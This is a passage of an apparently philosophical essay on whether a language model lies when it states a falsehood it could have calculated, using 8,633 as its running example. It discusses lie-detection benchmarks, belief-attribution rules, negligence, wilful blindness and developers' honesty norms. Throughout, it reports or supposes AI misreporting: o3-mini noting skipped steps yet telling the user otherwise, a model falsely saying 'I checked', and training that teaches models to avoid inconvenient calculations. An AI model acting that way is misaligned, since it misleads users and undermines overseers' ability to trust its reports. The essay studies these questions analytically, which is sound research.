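The results in the column for instructed lies come from Varied Deception, a test that Cooney and colleagues built from about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. It uses 64 prompts that encourage lying and 64 that encourage honesty. They include a question only if the model answers it correctly under a neutral prompt, which they take as evidence that it believes the correct answer. They define lying by what the model knows in the same conversation, but in this test they infer that knowledge from a different conversation. They acknowledge that some prompts, especially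 role-play prompts, may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false answer. They use the test mainly to compare detectors.

For trivia, a model's answer to a neutral prompt is a reasonable guide to what it knows when asked to lie. A model that can name a novel's author under a neutral prompt will usually still have the name available when someone asks it to lie. The same inference wouldn't be reasonable for questions that need calculation.

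### Three kinds of evidence for a belief

A definition that Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use to label false statements combines evidence from the conversation with evidence from outside it. They call a statement a knowing falsehood if the model believes, in the context C, that the statement is false. C is everything that comes before the model's final reply, including its hidden reasoning. A model believes *s* in C if any one of three conditions holds:

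- **Contextual evidence.** C contains clear evidence for *s*, such as a result from a tool that the model has used.
- **Neutral elicitation.** C contains a pressure or incentive that the testers expect to make the model deny *s*, and the model affirms *s* with high probability once they remove it. They have to make the smallest change to C that removes the pressure.
- **Belief from training.** The model performs well on training material that it could not have predicted well without internalising *s*.

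This is a same-context definition in form, because it depends on what the model believes in C. But two of the conditions let testers establish that belief with evidence from other contexts. This suggests that part of the disagreement between the two rules is about evidence rather than the meaning of lying. A researcher can think that a lie requires knowledge in the same conversation and still treat an answer from a neutral conversation as good evidence of that knowledge, if the two conversations are similar enough.

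The requirement to make the smallest change therefore matters. MASK replaces the whole scenario with a plain question, which may put the model in a very different situation. If the testers remove only the pressure from C, the facts, role and length limits stay the same. When the original prompt asks for a one-word answer about 8,633, the edited prompt does too. A model that answers "prime" both times then gives no sign of believing that the number is composite, even if it could do the divisions well elsewhere.

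The condition about context depends on what counts as "clear" evidence. A line of working that reads 89 × 97 = 8,633 surely qualifies. The number 8,633 alone does not. Anyone can derive its factors from it, but if that were enough, every false answer about a number would be a knowing falsehood. A harder case is a model that has written down the remainder when 8,633 is divided by each prime up to 89, but hasn't noticed that the last remainder is zero. The evidence is in the context, and the conclusion is one obvious step away. Hollinsworth and colleagues don't say whether the model must have drawn that conclusion.

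The condition also does not require the model to use the evidence. A coding agent may read a line in a file that contradicts its final report and never take that line into account in hundreds of later steps. By this condition, the agent still believes the line. This lets testers label a transcript without studying the model that produced it, but it may count an oversight as a knowing falsehood.

Belief from training covers both well-known facts and goals that researchers have deliberately trained into a model. It doesn't normally extend to consequences of those facts, such as the factors of 8,633. Even a model that learned those factors in training, and so met the condition, might fail to recall them when answering, as Joan failed to recall her trip to Ghent.

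### How close the same-context rule is to occurrent belief

The same-context rule is close to requiring an occurrent belief, because a model normally satisfies it if the truth is active in its reasoning when it speaks, but not if it could have worked out the truth but didn't. However, a model can know something in the conversation without having it active at the right time. For example, it may have factored 8,633 at the start of a long session and answered a question about the number much later, when the result no longer influenced its reply.

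A stored fact can also count as known in the conversation. A model told to give a wrong capital for Australia doesn't need to write "Canberra" first to know that "Sydney" is wrong. Tests of this kind rarely check whether the fact is also active in the model's computation at that point.

Cooney and colleagues' wording is stricter than occurrent belief in one way. It requires the model to know that it is lying, which seems to involve being aware that its statement conflicts with its belief. Pepp thinks a person can be untruthful without consciously noticing it. A model might likewise actively represent the number's factors while it writes "prime", out of habit or because of an instruction, without representing its answer as a lie. In practice, Cooney and colleagues look for the hidden belief in the model's reasoning, so they may not need to settle whether lying requires this awareness.

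When testers follow a model's false statement by asking "did you lie?", the model may work out the truth only then, so its reply may not show what it knew when it made the statement. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's yes-or-no reply, and Cooney and colleagues let reasoning models think before they give it. This is unlikely to matter for a lie about the user's gender, but it could matter a great deal for a lie about a number. For questions that need calculation, a tester who wants to know what the model had already worked out should look only at what came before the original answer.

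### One set of answers with three lie rates

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. A model under pressure answers 100 yes-or-no questions, each about whether a number is prime. It isn't allowed any working, and it gets 50 wrong. Assume it believes the other 50 answers.

The testers then ask about the 50 wrong answers in neutral conversations, still without step-by-step working. The model consistently contradicts 20 of its earlier answers, repeats 10 and gives inconsistent replies about the other 20. By MASK's method, the 20 contradicted answers are lies, and the model has no belief in the 20 inconsistent cases.

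If the testers let the model work through the questions in the neutral conversations, it answers 48 of the 50 correctly and so contradicts 48 of its earlier statements. Finally, suppose the testers can reliably read the model's internal state in the original conversations, and it represents the right answer in 15 cases.

| How the testers decide what the model knew | Lies among 100 answers | Honesty score |
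|---|---|---|
| Neutral questions without working | 20 | 80% |
| Neutral questions with working | 48 | 52% |
| Internal state in the original conversation | 15 | 85% |

The model's statements under pressure are the same in all three rows. If the 48 lies in the second row include all 20 from the first, the other 28 concern numbers on which the model had repeated its mistake or wavered when it had to answer at once. For those 28, the neutral conversations provide no evidence that the model could have told the truth under the conditions in which it made the statement.

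The last row may include lies that the first row doesn't. A model might work out the truth silently under pressure but fail to do so when a shorter, neutral prompt gives it less text to process. It might also answer a neutral question correctly without having had the answer under pressure. The last row also depends on reading the model's activations reliably, which researchers can't yet take for granted.

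Allowing more working in the neutral conversations also counts against more capable models. Suppose a weaker model gives the same 100 answers under pressure as the stronger model but, with working, can correct only 30 of its 50 mistakes. Its lie rate would be 30%, compared with 48% for the stronger model. Ren and colleagues avoid much of this problem by asking mainly about facts. A larger model may still have more beliefs to contradict, so they repeated their analysis without the examples on which a model had no belief. Larger models still tended to lie more, but the relationship was weaker.

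To isolate the effect of pressure, testers can ask each question in four ways, with and without pressure and with and without room to work, then compare answers that had the same reasoning budget. If the model, answering without working, is usually right in a neutral conversation but not under pressure, the pressure has probably affected its answer. If it is right only when it has room to work, regardless of pressure, the false answer looks like a mistake. The example above doesn't include answers with working under pressure, which would be especially useful because the model's reasoning might show it reaching the truth before it said something else.

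The questions also have to involve the same kind of task, because checking a factor takes less work than finding one. In their advice on verifying beliefs, Cooney and colleagues warn that starting a model's reply with part of the answer may change what the model believes. Giving the model a factor in the question carries a similar risk.

### The five cases under each rule

The next table applies the same-context rule and the two versions of neutral elicitation to the five cases. It assumes that the model says "prime" whenever it has to answer without working, finds the factors 89 and 97 whenever it has room to work, and hadn't found them when it spoke in cases A, C, D and E.

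| Case | Neutral question, no working | Neutral question, with working | Same-context rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: answers "prime" at once | Not a lie | Lie | Not a lie |
| B: writes down the factors, then says "prime" | Not a lie | Lie | Lie |
| C: says "prime", but accepts 89 × 97 when asked | No belief | Lie | Not a lie |
| D: says "prime" with a motive and without checking | Not a lie | Lie | Not a lie |
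| E: "it is prime" | Not a lie | Lie | Not a lie |
| E: "I checked" | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Lie if the model knew that it hadn't checked |

Case B shows that a small budget isn't always the cautious choice. When the testers ask the question in a new conversation and demand an immediate answer, the model no longer has the working that led it to the factors. It sincerely says "prime", which matches its original answer, so the testers miss the clearest lie of the five. To match the conditions in case B, they would have to give the model its original working or a large enough budget to redo it.

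The result in case C is "no belief" because of MASK's indirect questions. If one of them is whether 8,633 is divisible by 89, the model says yes, which contradicts its direct answer. The model in case A might do the same if the testers asked it that question. The result can therefore be "not a lie" or "no belief" depending on whether a question mentions a factor, though neither result adds to the lie rate.

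The definition Hollinsworth and colleagues use gives the same verdicts as the same-context rule, as long as the testers remove only the pressure and keep the limit on working. B is a knowing falsehood because the model's reasoning contains the factors. In D, the model still says "prime" when its sales incentive is removed, so neutral elicitation provides no evidence that it believed otherwise.

Testers can't use a separate neutral conversation to test the claim "I checked" in case E, because nothing has happened there that the model could have checked. The evidence has to come from the conversation in which the model made the claim. o3-mini noted in its reasoning that it had skipped steps, then told the user that it had not. The note was contextual evidence of a knowing falsehood. In the same reply, o3-mini said that 6,340,427 was prime, which would count as a lie only if the testers let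 it do the whole factoring calculation when they asked again.

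## Whether a falsehood the speaker could have worked out should count as a lie

Testers disagree about whether a model already knows what it could have calculated. Both sides have good reasons, but some of those reasons concern whether the model did something wrong rather than whether it lied.

### The case for requiring active knowledge

The argument for counting only what the speaker has already worked out goes like this:

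1. A liar knows, or at least believes, that what she says is false.
2. Nobody knows or believes what she hasn't yet worked out.
3. The speaker of an underived falsehood could have worked out that it is false, but hasn't.
4. So an underived falsehood isn't a lie.

Most definitions of lying support the claim that a liar must believe that what she says is false. Experiments can help show whether a model gave a particular false answer without working out that it was false, when it could have done so. The weak point of the argument is the claim that nobody believes what she hasn't worked out.

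Liars often say things whose falsity they have never considered. Martin, who left university after one term, might tell a new colleague that he sat his chemistry finals in a heatwave. He is plainly lying, even though he has probably never had the thought "I didn't sit my finals in a heatwave". That conclusion follows from what he knows about his time at university, but he has had no reason to draw it.

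A defender of the argument can say that Martin's case is like the fifty planets. He would be astonished to find a photograph of himself in the exam hall, so he already expects his story to be false, and he also knows that he is making it up. The claim about belief therefore needs an exception for consequences this easy to infer. The exception doesn't cover 8,633, because a model that has just called the number prime would presumably not flag it in a list of primes.

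The argument requires only that a liar have a belief that is ready to affect what they do, so it can accommodate the usual objection that people lie without thinking about the truth. Martin lies about his degree while thinking about lunch, but he has had the relevant belief for twenty years. A model that has never factored 8,633 has no such belief about its factors.

If speakers count as knowing any truth they could work out, ordinary slips would also count as lies. An experienced bookkeeper who tells a client that an invoice comes to £418 when it comes to £481 would be lying. So would a chess commentator who says that White is winning and misses a mate in two, or a mathematician who announces a theorem that contradicts her own axioms. But a trainee who can't add would be making an honest mistake if he gave the bookkeeper's wrong total, because he couldn't have worked out the right one.

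People don't call a bookkeeper's wrong total a lie just because she could have worked out the right one, since the remedy depends on whether she made a mistake or was stealing. Her employer can address a mistake by giving her more time or a better spreadsheet, but if she was stealing, more time won't help and might make things worse. People who train language models face the same choice of remedies, so the word "lie" is more useful to them if it covers only deliberate falsehoods and not errors the model could have avoided.

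### The case for counting available knowledge

People who favour a broader standard tend to argue from the listener's position. A user who reads that 8,633 is prime can't see what the model has worked out. If she relies on the number to protect her messages, anyone who factors it can read them, whether the model was lying or guessing. Evans and colleagues likewise point out that the harm done by an AI system's falsehoods doesn't depend on whether the system could be said to believe them.

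That seems right, but it would be just as true if the model couldn't have known better. Suppose a respected table of primes contains a misprint, and a model that can't divide repeats it. The user's messages are no safer than if the model could have caught the error. An argument from reliance alone would make every harmful falsehood a lie, including those the speaker could not have avoided, and hardly anyone who wants to count available knowledge would accept that.

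The more serious argument is that if a falsehood counts as a lie only when the model has worked out that it is false, the model can avoid lying by not working things out. Suppose a company trains a sales model with a reward for each sale and a penalty whenever its written reasoning reveals that it knew a claim was false. For this model, finding the factors of 8,633 can only reduce its reward. It may learn to skip the divisions without ever planning to stay ignorant.

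Evans and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call "strategic delusion". If training rewards a system both for honesty and for saying a certain false thing, the system can satisfy both demands by coming to believe the false thing. A developer might even cause this deliberately, perhaps by having the system's beliefs change only for as long as it needs to state the falsehood. Skipping a calculation looks like an easier way to get the same result, since the system only has to lack a true belief rather than acquire a false one.

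So a company that only forbids its models to lie leaves out many falsehoods they could have detected, but a model that states one of these hasn't necessarily lied. A driver who never looks at his speedometer can say truthfully that he didn't know he was doing 50 in a 30 zone. The police can fine him without concluding that he knew, because speeding is an offence whatever the driver knew. Similarly, the sales model's training gives the company a reason to require checking, or to penalise false statements whether or not the model knew they were false. Evans and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion, and recommend that AI systems should aim to say only what is true, with honesty as one part of a broader standard.

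Calling a statement a lie because the speaker could have worked out that it was false would also remove a valuable feature of honesty, which is that a system with limited abilities can be perfectly honest. Such a system only has to avoid saying what it doesn't believe. Evans and colleagues think it may be possible to build a fully honest system, whereas any system that says a great deal will sometimes be wrong. If honesty meant never contradicting anything it could have worked out, the system would first have to work out everything relevant to what it was about to say. It could avoid this by adding "I haven't checked" to most of its statements, which might be good practice, but it seems odd to say that it would be lying if it didn't.

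### Falsehoods that were easy to avoid

One compromise is to count a falsehood as a lie if the speaker could *easily* have worked out that it was false. On this view, Martin lies about the heatwave, but the model does not lie when it says a famous conjecture is false the week before proving it. Whether the 8,633 case counts as a lie depends on what we mean by "easily". This compromise fits the way people argue, since "You must have known" is a natural response to someone who gets something simple wrong, and much less natural if the question was hard.

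The first objection to counting a falsehood as a lie when the speaker could have worked out the truth is the familiar one that the line is vague. This isn't decisive, since lying is already vague in other ways, but vagueness is a bigger problem here because unclear cases are common. Language models get many answers wrong that they could have got right with between a dozen and a few thousand tokens of working, and whether these count as lies would depend on where somebody chose to draw the line.

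The line between a mistake and a lie also moves as models improve. That is harmless if "easily" refers to the speaker's own abilities, since what is easy for an accountant may be hard for her client. It is stranger if "easily" refers to what AI systems in general can do. Suppose a model whose weights haven't changed since 2023 still says that 8,633 is prime. If a rival company releases a system that can easily factor such numbers, the old model's answer would turn from a mistake into a lie, although the model itself hadn't changed. A standard of care can reasonably move like this. A doctor today might be careless for not ordering an MRI scan, though a doctor in 1960 wasn't. But whether the doctor in 1960 lied to her patient can't depend on what somebody invented later.

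The compromise also misclassifies slips as lies. The bookkeeper's sum was easy. Most slips by competent people involve easy things, because they find most of their work easy, so a rule that counts easily avoidable falsehoods as lies will include the ones we normally put down to carelessness. Pepp's muddled host also missed something easy, and he wasn't lying either.

If a conclusion is obvious, the speaker has probably drawn it already, and her denial is harder to believe. That seems to be what is right about saying "you must have known." But this inference needs care with language models, which fail at some things that people find trivial. Opus 4.5, for example, failed when it had to add six to Euler's age at death and name the element with that atomic number. A juror who assumed that anyone would have seen the answer would have been wrong about the model.

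### Negligent falsehood

If the answer in case A isn't a lie, it may still be a fault, and "negligent falsehood" is the most natural name for it. To decide whether an AI system could feasibly have recognised that a statement was too likely to be false, Evans and colleagues would have an evaluator consider what information the system had, how well contemporary AI can understand the topic, and what standard of evidence suits the subject. They explicitly exclude why the system made the statement.

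In case A, the model needed only to be able to recognise that "prime" was too likely to be false, which is much easier than finding 89 and 97. Ruling out 2, 3 and 5 as factors leaves about a 41% chance that the number is prime, so a model that has done this can know that an unqualified "prime" is more likely to be false than true. Evans and colleagues add that even a statement that is more than 50% likely to be true can be unacceptable if the system expresses it with far more confidence than is warranted. How many divisions the model ought to have done therefore matters less, since it could have said in about three words that it was guessing.

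A model can't hedge if the software only lets it print "prime" or "composite", and the fault then seems to lie with whoever set it up that way. Evans and colleagues allow for this by dividing responsibility between the developer, who may have built a system that doesn't aim reliably at truth, and the "principal", the person or company that instructs it. They would blame neither if the falsehood came from a source the system had good reason to trust, such as the misprinted table.

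In case C, the model's first answer is neither more nor less negligent than in case A, because finding the factors was no more feasible. But if the conversation continues after the model has accepted that 89 × 97 = 8,633, leaving its first answer uncorrected or repeating it is much harder to excuse, and repeating it could well be a lie.

The test gives the same result for case D as for case A because it ignores motives. This is strange, since the model in case D has the goal of selling an encryption product. Evans and colleagues suggest that more complex standards might eventually consider whether a falsehood was motivated or random. They separately use the term "lie" for motivated falsehoods, which may confuse people. They define an AI system's lie as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure on it to be true. They acknowledge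 that this departs from ordinary usage, and explain that in 2021 it was unclear how to ascribe beliefs to AI systems at all.

In a footnote, Evans and colleagues sketch a more exact version. A statement is a lie if, across many slightly different situations, it varies closely with what would benefit the speaker and hardly at all with the facts. A tester could try this on case D by giving the sales model a hundred numbers, half of them prime, and varying which ones its product depends on. If the model says "prime" whenever a sale depends on it, and otherwise answers fairly accurately, its answers are lies in this sense, even where it did no division. They grant that people with self-serving biases show weak forms of the same pattern and that this doesn't make them all liars. So the test detects something worth knowing about a model, but it doesn't show that case D is a lie in the ordinary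 sense.

### Wilful ignorance

Courts have long dealt with people who arrange not to know things. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court considered a Hong Kong company that had bought a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The company then hired a lawyer to find out whether its own fryer infringed any American patents, but didn't tell him that it had copied SEB's. He failed to find SEB's patent and reported no infringement.

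The law in question required knowledge that the conduct infringed a patent. The Court held that wilful blindness could substitute for knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court distinguished this from recklessness, where someone merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and from negligence, where someone should have known of the risk but didn't.

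Case D doesn't meet these conditions as it stands. A sales model that says "prime" without thinking has no belief that the number is probably composite, and it has done nothing to avoid finding out. Not dividing is probably not a deliberate action in the Court's sense. Even a model that had worked out the 41% figure would think the number only slightly more likely to be composite than prime, which is a risk but hardly a "high probability".

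The case changes if a customer's engineer tells the model that a rival firm has already factored the number, and the model finds this credible. Suppose the model then runs a program that tries only divisors below 50, which it knows can't settle the question, and tells the customer that the check found no factors and the number is prime. This closely resembles the case of hiring a lawyer without mentioning the fryer.

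I would also call the model's answer of "prime" a lie, because the model thinks the number is probably composite. It therefore meets Marsili's condition of being more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. My reason is not that the model could have found the factors. Anyone who satisfies the first half of the Court's test and then denies the suspected fact also meets Marsili's condition. The statement is insincere because of the speaker's suspicion, and the effort to avoid confirming that suspicion mainly makes the speaker look worse.

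The doctrine of wilful blindness therefore gives the available-knowledge standard less support than one might expect. The Court required the defendant to actually believe that a fact was highly probable, and the model in case A has no such belief. It is also debatable whether wilful blindness is a kind of knowledge or only deserves the same treatment. Justice Kennedy, the only dissenter, argued that it is not knowledge and that judges shouldn't extend a statute by analogy.

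The doctrine also doesn't apply to a model that has learned in training to skip inconvenient calculations, since such a model needn't suspect anything. It might apply to the developer, because a company that thinks its training has probably taught a model not to check, and avoids running the test that would confirm this, is much more like the firm with the fryer.

### Bullshit

Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit*, published as a book in 2005, gave philosophers another name for the fault. In Frankfurt's sense, a liar has to keep track of the truth to conceal it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true because he only wants to make a certain impression. Bullshitting seems to describe the behavior of the sales model in case D fairly well. Its claim that 8,633 is prime is meant to convince the customer, and it would make the same claim whatever the number's factors were.

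*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling 2025) argues that language models in general fit Frankfurt's description, and that this claim doesn't require them to have beliefs or intentions. On DeVilling's version, a statement is bullshit when its confident tone depends on the impression it will make and not on the evidence for it. DeVilling attributes this tone to training on human ratings. Raters like complete, fluent answers and mark down "I don't know", so the model learns to sound sure. In October 2024, a user asked a commercial model for the time in Tokyo. It replied that it was 3:47 pm, then admitted when challenged that it had no access to the time.

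The model couldn't have worked out the time in Tokyo with any amount of reasoning, but it could have worked out in one step that it had no clock. Similarly, a model that has just answered that 8,633 is prime may need many steps to find the number's factors but very few to work out that it hasn't looked for them.

DeVilling also explains how a model can mislead people even when its confidence is accurate. Suppose it is 70% confident in each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence is perfect by the usual statistical measures, but if it states all 50 answers flatly, a user who trusts them will be wrong 30% of the time without warning. Case A is an extreme example when the model gives "prime" a probability of 52% and then asserts it without qualification.

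DeVilling goes too far in saying that truth plays no part in what such training rewards. Raters sometimes notice falsehoods, and developers can directly reward a model for correct final answers to mathematics problems, which a program can check. DeVilling mentions that Anthropic includes truthfulness among its training principles, but thinks that raters' preference for confident answers still works against it. That may have been a fair description of the models of 2024, at least on questions where raters couldn't easily check the answers.

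A deeper problem with inferring a model's indifference to truth from its training is that a process that doesn't reward truth can still produce something that cares about it. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, whatever they believed, but that didn't make all people bullshitters. Finding out whether a model is indifferent to truth requires looking at its answers. If it calls 8,634 composite and 8,641 prime, and goes wrong mostly on numbers like 8,633, which is composite but has no small factors, its answers depend on the facts as far as its quick judgement allows, and I would call that guessing. If it says "prime" to everything because "prime" sounds like an answer, "bullshit" is a fair description.

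Cases A and C may or may not count as bullshit, therefore, though in case C a model that promptly accepts 89 × 97 when someone asks is at least responsive to the facts at that point. Case D fits the description best of the three. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater enemy of the truth than lying, so someone who says case D isn't a lie isn't necessarily judging the model leniently.

### Saying "I checked"

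The reply in case E is "I checked, it is prime". The claim about the number gets the same verdict as in case A. The claim about checking is what Evans and colleagues call a "self-regarding" statement, like "I don't know" or "That's everything I know about the topic". It can be a lie even if the model believes that the number is prime. In one way it is also more harmful than the claim about the number, because it gives the user a reason not to check for herself.

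To lie about having checked, the model has to believe that it didn't check. It doesn't need a view about the factors of 8,633. Sometimes it doesn't need much insight into its own workings either, because if checking means running a program or writing out the divisions, the text of the conversation shows whether that happened. The model does have to understand what would count as a check and have registered that none took place. o3-mini had gone further and recorded in writing which steps it skipped. A model that has the transcript but has never compared it with its claim has again stated a falsehood that it could have worked out but didn't, this time about itself.

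Silent computation is a harder case. A model that answers at once might conceivably have tested several divisors in parallel, and it might be unable to tell whether it did. Claude, for example, misdescribed how it had added 36 and 59. The better a model is at reasoning without written steps, the less it can infer about its own processing from their absence. If such a model says "I checked" and means that it ran a test of this kind internally, it probably has no grounds for the claim. That would be negligent, and perhaps bullshit, but it would be a lie only under a definition like Carson's, which requires just that the speaker not believe what she says.

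However, people normally say "I checked" to mean that they took a second, deliberate look. Glancing at the back door as I came in doesn't count as checking it. In this sense, any computation that produced the answer in the first place wouldn't count as a check either. A model that has given one immediate answer and nothing else can know that there was no second look without knowing anything about its activations. So case E is often a better candidate for a lie than the difficulty of introspection would suggest.

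The timing of the question matters too. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, explains that a ChatGPT conversation may grow too long for the model to process (OpenAI, 2025). The software then drops part of it, and users may not realise which parts the model can still see. If a user asks a hundred messages later whether the model really did the divisions, the relevant text may be gone. Answering "yes" would then no longer contradict a record that the model can read, and the honest reply would be that it can't tell.

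Evans and colleagues expect a system's statements about itself to be hard to evaluate until researchers can reliably read its internal states. Until then, evaluators have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the system's behaviour fits those statements, and this will often be insufficient. They still consider the statements important because a user who doubts an answer can ask follow-up questions ("Did you try every prime up to 89?"). This works as long as the system never deliberately tells a falsehood to cover up an earlier failing. A false "I checked" is particularly damaging because it undermines the questioning that the user would have relied on to catch the mistake about the number.

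### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The honesty norms that developers publish could in principle require more than sincerity. Philosophers distinguish between a rule that you should assert only what you believe and a stricter rule that you should assert only what your evidence makes it reasonable to believe. A sincere guess that 8,633 is prime satisfies the first rule and breaks the second. Zheng and colleagues tested which of these rules language models apply by asking them what a speaker could say. When her evidence supported one thing and she believed the opposite, the models' answers favored asserting what she believed. The tested models therefore seem to have learned the first rule rather than the second.

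OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This rules out case B, because a model that has found the factors and says "prime" isn't truthful about what it knows. The claim to have checked is covered too, since it concerns what the model does. The standard also rules out versions of case A in which the model is uncertain but presents its guess as a fact.

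That summary doesn't require the model to do the divisions. The nearest thing to a duty to check comes under a different value, care, which includes doing work that people can rely on, and that seems to me the right place for it. The 2025 version was similar. OpenAI listed "execution errors", such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, separately from "misaligned goals", and its remedies for them included trying to avoid factual and reasoning errors and expressing uncertainty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the new version puts both under a single heading for failures that originate with the model, and says he would have kept them apart. He has a point if the aim is to distinguish a lie from a miscalculation, although "misaligned goals" also included innocent misunderstandings of what the user wanted.

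OpenAI has been more specific about some statements that models make about themselves. Its *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to its Model Spec and removed guidance written for models that couldn't reason before answering. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the October version, a model must not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has. This is stricter than a ban on lying, because a model could break the rule while believing that it had deleted a file. If the same rule applied to "I checked", nobody would need to prove that the model knew it hadn't checked.

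The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, should not tell even white lies, and should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. It lists careful work when nobody will check, and honesty about what one did and didn't do, among the marks of a good professional. It also treats honesty as partly a matter of keeping track of the truth and not deceiving oneself, which partly addresses the worry about strategic delusion. A model that learned to avoid calculations with inconvenient results would fail to be honest in this broad sense, even if none of its statements were lies.

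Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference may matter for falsehoods the speaker could have worked out, because a rule about statements is easier to satisfy through ignorance than an ideal of caring about the truth. In case A, though, the two documents seem to require much the same thing. Both prohibit saying what the model believes to be false, and neither requires it to verify every claim first, which would waste effort on most questions. A model that replied "Probably not prime, but I haven't checked" would meet both standards without doing any division. Both documents describe the companies' aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet its own.
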